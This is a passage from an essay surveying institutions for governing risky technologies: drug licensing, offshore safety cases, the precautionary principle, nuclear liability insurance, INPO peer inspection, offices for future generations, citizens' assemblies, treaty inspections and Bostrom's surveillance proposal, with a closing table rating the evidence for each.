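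The managers who overruled the engineers in the *Challenger* case had heard their warning directly, so better information would not have been enough there either. Kroll and colleagues argue that this is typical, and that in many famous disasters people knew about the hazards beforehand but, for social, political or economic reasons, did not act. Their examples are all disasters, so they can't show how often warnings change decisions. But the Washington collision fits their description closely.

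Barkett and colleagues propose that organisations record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the chain of managers who are under pressure to deliver. At NASA, this might have brought the argument about the seals to the officials with the final say. Written answers alone are less effective. After the Washington collision, the FAA sent 33 of them to the NTSB, which rejected a third of them but had no power to make the FAA change its position.

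## Institutions meant to change incentives and authority

Other institutions have more power than the NTSB. Some make developers prove that a product is safe, or pay for the harm it does. Others give outsiders a say in whether the work goes ahead.

### Approval before use

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the mixture without testing its safety. The mixture killed more than 100 people. Since 1938 companies have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Since 1962 they have also had to prove that it works and wait for approval. Companies therefore can't sell a new drug they haven't tested, whereas General Motors began selling leaded petrol without testing it.

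The best-known success came in 1960 and 1961, when the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because its maker had too little evidence of safety. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, but fewer than 20 known cases were in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

Delay also causes deaths. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. The law probably didn't cause all of the fall, since fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in the 1970s that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then found that it damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew the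 tablets. Wardell may still have been right that practolol would have saved more people than it harmed.

A 1992 law gives better evidence about delay. It let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Much of the earlier delay therefore protected nobody. Reviews can also be too fast. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, although FDA staff disputed their data.

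A single standard of proof also suits some diseases badly. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs against the harm from rejecting effective ones. They calculated that the best figure would be 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

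In July 1988 fire and explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Since 1992 British regulators have required each offshore operator to write a "safety case", in which the operator identifies what could cause a major accident, describes the defences, and argues that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The platform may not operate until the regulator accepts the safety case. Regulators rely on a written argument because nobody can run a thousand platforms to measure how often they explode, the way companies test a drug on thousands of patients.

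From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies worked in both. The United States relied mainly on detailed rules, so the gap may partly reflect differences in regulation. But most offshore deaths come from ordinary accidents such as falls, and a low rate of those is weak evidence of a low risk of a disaster like Piper Alpha.

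The author of a safety case wants a particular answer, so its value depends on the regulator's ability to find what is wrong with it. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of the Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the company preparing its safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Parson writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that environmental impact assessments, too, have often become a matter of procedure.

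### The precautionary principle

Prior approval applies a form of the precautionary principle to one industry. The principle has a weak form and a strong one. Under the weak form, set out in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to this, but it does not specify which measures to take. The strong form forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters prove it safe.

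The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, it forbids running Germany's nuclear reactors, because an accident is possible, and also forbids closing them, because smoke from the coal burned in their place kills people. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people tend to notice the dangers of a new technology and overlook the dangers of going without it.

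In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting the rule to cases where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is realistic and unacceptable, and people would lose little they care about by avoiding it. A ban on mirror organisms comes close to meeting these conditions, but a ban on a new cancer drug does not, because patients could die without it. Gardiner's version avoids the contradiction, but it leaves most disputes over technology undecided.

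Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, replies that regulators should apply the same standard of evidence to the precaution as to the danger. If a possible reactor accident counts against nuclear power, the deaths from coal burned in its place must count against closing the reactors. This also removes the contradiction, but it requires regulators to compare harms, which is much of what Sunstein wanted. Sunstein accepts a precautionary rule for catastrophes if governments consider the cost of a precaution and the new risks it would create.

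The European Commission's guidance of 2000 is closer to Steel's version than to the strong form. It says that precautions should be proportionate, and that officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting and review the measures as evidence arrives. Critics who say European law demands proof of zero risk are therefore wrong. It is harder to establish whether officials follow the guidance, because the count of false positives depends heavily on who classifies the cases.

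### Liability and compulsory insurance

A developer who must pay for any harm has a reason to look for it, even if no regulator understands the technology. But developers with limited assets cannot pay for the largest disasters, so governments sometimes require insurance. The US Price–Anderson Act of 1957 does this for nuclear power, but it also caps the industry's liability.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the cap on liability helped encourage private investment. Each plant owner now buys $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to a pool, which brings total coverage to more than $16 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), Congress would have to approve any payment beyond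 that limit. Owners of the 95 reactors would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so they would take nearly seven years to fill the pool.

The cap matters because a nuclear accident can cost far more than $16 billion. Earth Track, which campaigns against energy subsidies, calculates that even the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima is more than 15 times the largest sum the American pool could supply. Suppose an accident would cost $200 billion, and a safety device would cut its yearly probability by 1 in 100,000:

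| Who benefits | Loss from the accident | Yearly value of the device |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including the public | $200 billion | $2 million |
| The nuclear industry and its insurers | $16 billion | $160,000 |
| The plant's owner, through its share of the pool | About $165 million | About $1,650 |

The owner would also lose the reactor, and if that loss came to $5 billion, the device would be worth another $50,000 a year, still far below $2 million. The risk of losing the plant therefore gives the owner some incentive to consider its hazards, but much too little. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) overstates the problem when it objects that sharing the cost leaves owners with no incentive to consider the hazards of their own plants.

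Removing the cap would not fix this by itself, because a bankrupt owner still could not pay. Requiring owners to insure themselves for more would help. Dubin and Rothwell (1987) found in *Preparing for the Improbable* that larger contributions to the pool increase the incentive to install safety systems.

Economists disagree about how much the cap is worth to the industry. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, put its value before 1982 at $60 million per reactor per year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that paper, showed that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten, which would make it $6 million to $15 million. No American accident has exceeded the private insurance, so the pool remains untested. Congress has nevertheless extended the arrangement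 to the end of 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024).

The best evidence that insurance can prevent accidents comes from petrol stations. A state fund in Michigan used to pay for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks, and it charged safe and unsafe stations the same. When the state closed the fund, owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for old or badly protected tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared Michigan with neighbouring states and estimated that the change cut leaks by more than 20%.

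Insurers could set those prices because tanks leak often enough to leave a record of losses. No such record exists for a technology's first catastrophe, so the premium would be partly a guess. Liability can also make companies abandon useful products. In the 1980s, lawsuits claiming that a whooping cough vaccine caused lasting brain damage led most American manufacturers to stop making it, although later research did not support the claim. Congress set up a no-fault compensation scheme in 1986 to keep vaccines on the market.

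### Nuclear operators policing each other

The Price–Anderson pool gives every reactor owner a reason to worry about the safety of other owners' plants. The accident at Three Mile Island gave them a stronger reason, because another accident anywhere might have ended nuclear power in the United States. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is named for this shared fate. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants.

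The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 blowout that killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico, described the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of some 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at each site. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of the 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting.

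The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could not close a plant, but it worked alongside regulators who could. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on duty. The plant operator's response did not satisfy them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually ordered a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's grades also affected what utilities paid to insure their plants against damage, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost that insurance.

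David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, measured the risk of unplanned shutdowns, which strain equipment and can turn a small fault into a serious one. At 47 nuclear plants, the average risk fell by 20% between 1976–1979 and 1980–1985, and by 1986–1991 it was down by nearly half. Most of the improvement was at plants with poor records, where peer pressure should matter most. But unusually bad records also tend to improve by chance, and the regulator increased its own inspections over the same years. Every utility had joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of 1980, so there were no non-members to compare them with.

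Conditions for peer pressure were unusually good. The industry had 66 fixed sites and few designs. Utilities mostly sold power in separate territories, so they had little to lose by sharing information. INPO paid salaries that attracted experts, and according to Ellis, its former head, it worked only on nuclear safety. Even so, in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the relief valve had stuck in 1977, found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the top of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed it growing.

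Self-policing has done worse where those conditions were missing. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008, after the banks had misjudged the housing market. The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme after a gas leak killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984. The commission on the Gulf blowout credited Responsible Care with effective peer pressure, but Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had cut pollution more slowly than other chemical companies.

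*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for suppliers, though several others say they may join later. The regulator also plans fewer inspections, which its chairman justifies partly by the industry's strong safety culture. That culture developed among companies that feared both INPO and the regulator, and it may not survive if either oversees companies less closely.

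Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that an accident at one AI company could hurt all the others, and that these companies could learn from the nuclear industry. Like nuclear utilities, they fear a rival's accident, but they compete for the same customers and guard their methods, which makes them more like oil companies than utilities.

### Offices for future generations

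Unlike utilities, people who are not yet born cannot speak for themselves. Some governments have appointed someone to speak for them, in the hope of acting before a disaster. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who work on AI or biotechnology policy, several of whom thought only a disaster would bring better rules.

| Office | Main power | What became of it |
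|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, from 2001 | To ask for time to comment on bills | Parliament left the post empty in 2006 and abolished it in 2010 |
| Hungary's commissioner, from 2008 | To investigate complaints and go to court | The government merged it into a general ombudsman's office in 2012, with weaker powers |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, permanent since 2000 | To report to parliament | Still at work |
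| Wales's commissioner, from 2016 | To advise and review public bodies | Still at work |

Wales is the clearest case where such an office may have influenced a decision. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, criticised a plan for a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport. An inspector recommended building it after a long inquiry, but in June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it. He cited the cost first, and said he gave the environmental damage more weight than the inspector had. He might have cancelled it without Howe's criticism. That year a judge called the law behind her office "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and refused to let a family use it to challenge a school closure.

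Hungary's commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, was among those who objected to a straw-burning power station near the Tokaj vineyards, and the project never went ahead. In Israel, the commissioner's power to slow a bill gave him bargaining power, but bargains made in private are hard to trace. Finland's committee of 17 members of parliament rarely handles bills. It has widened the range of issues politicians discuss, but there is no well-known case of it stopping a government decision.

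Legislators abolished or weakened the two offices with the most power to obstruct them, while the two that mainly advise have survived. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a difficult choice, because politicians can ignore an office that mainly advises and will remove one that can obstruct them. None of the four has had to decide about a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

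### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot to resemble the population hear evidence and make recommendations. Members do not need donations or votes, so they can support measures that a politician would avoid.

Ireland has the strongest record with citizens' assemblies. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France 150 citizens produced 149 climate proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

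Denmark began using small panels to assess new technologies in the 1980s. After a 1987 panel on gene technology, parliament excluded genetically modified animals from its first biotechnology research programme. This example doesn't show whether the exclusion was the right decision. Organisers choose the question and the experts, so they hold much of the influence that choosing panel members by lottery is meant to spread.

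### International inspection

No national body can restrain a foreign rival, but a treaty with inspections can help by giving each government evidence that the others have stopped. Rivals seem to need that evidence, judging by the race models. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure uranium and plutonium at civilian plants. For the material that is easiest to turn into a weapon, they aim to detect within about a month whether enough for a bomb has gone missing. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

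The main gap in nuclear inspections was undeclared activity. Inspectors regularly checked the material Iraq had declared, but learned of its large secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Many governments have since accepted wider inspections. In North Korea, the weakness was enforcement. Inspectors found in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but other governments could not make it stop. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

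Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can verify disarmament when governments cooperate. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, yet international investigators concluded that it used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

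In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Inspections probably deserve part of the credit, but the cost of a bomb and American promises to defend allies also discouraged governments from building one. Inspection is much harder when a weapon needs no rare material or large factory, as the Biological Weapons Convention showed.

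### Bostrom's case for surveillance and its critics

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most discoveries have been useful or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Nuclear bombs turned out to need materials that are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built one at home from common materials.

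Ordinary policing would fail in such a world. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 800 such people, and eight cities would be destroyed even if police stopped 99% of them. Bostrom concluded that protection against every such technology would require the ability to watch everyone and intervene within minutes, and effective global governance to restrain states. He imagined people wearing devices with cameras and microphones that officials would monitor with help from AI. He did not claim that a black ball exists, and he acknowledged that these powers could support a tyranny.

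Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that such proposals could create the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. Governments have often used a threat to take emergency powers and then kept them, which Cremer and Kemp call the "stomp reflex". In the United States, fear of a sudden nuclear attack left the president able to order a nuclear war alone. The organisations most likely to build dangerous technologies, such as armed forces and large technology companies, would also help run the surveillance. Cremer and Kemp would prefer to halt development of the most dangerous technologies.

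The danger of tyranny belongs in *C*, the cost of protection. Suppose a worldwide surveillance system had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and that this would be half as bad as the catastrophe the system was meant to prevent. Even if the system worked perfectly and had no other costs, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of the catastrophe were above 2.5%. Nobody knows these numbers, which is a good reason not to build the system before there is a specific threat. But banning a weapon that people could make at home would not avoid the danger of tyranny either, because somebody would have to enforce the ban in people's homes.

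Cremer and Kemp instead propose democratic control, in which assemblies of ordinary citizens would examine proposals and a wider public would approve them. They argue that diverse groups make better judgements and that voters will not accept risks that could kill them. In support of this, majorities restrained the greedy few in the game where players voted on a shared pool. But American voters did not reward preparation for disasters. Cremer and Kemp also cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons. But Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in 2017 that nearly 60% of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians to avoid a war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers.

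Another justification for democratic control, which does not depend on voters being wise, is that people who can remove a government can correct its mistakes, including excessive precautions. A permanent surveillance state might take that power away.

The designs address different failures, and the evidence for them varies greatly in quality:

| Design | Failure it addresses | Best evidence | Quality of the evidence |
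|---|---|---|---|
| Drug licensing | Companies sell products without looking for harm | Thalidomide; the effects of faster reviews | Good on delay, moderate on harm prevented |
| Safety cases | Operators overlook rare accidents in complex systems | Fewer deaths in European than American waters | Weak |
| Precautionary principle | Officials wait for proof until harm is irreversible | Mostly philosophical argument | Weak |
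| Liability with compulsory insurance | Owners ignore harm to others or cannot pay for it | Fewer fuel leaks in Michigan | Good for common accidents, absent for catastrophes |
| Industry self-policing | One careless company endangers the rest | Fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns | Moderate, but mixed with the effect of regulation |
| Offices for future generations | Governments pass risks to their successors | The cancelled Welsh motorway | Weak |
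| Citizens' assemblies | Politicians avoid difficult decisions | Ireland's abortion referendum | Moderate on influence, weak on whether decisions improve |
| International inspection | Rivals cannot trust each other to stop | Destruction of declared chemical weapons | Good for declared stocks, weak for hidden programmes |
| Worldwide surveillance | One person can cause a catastrophe | A thought experiment | None from practice |
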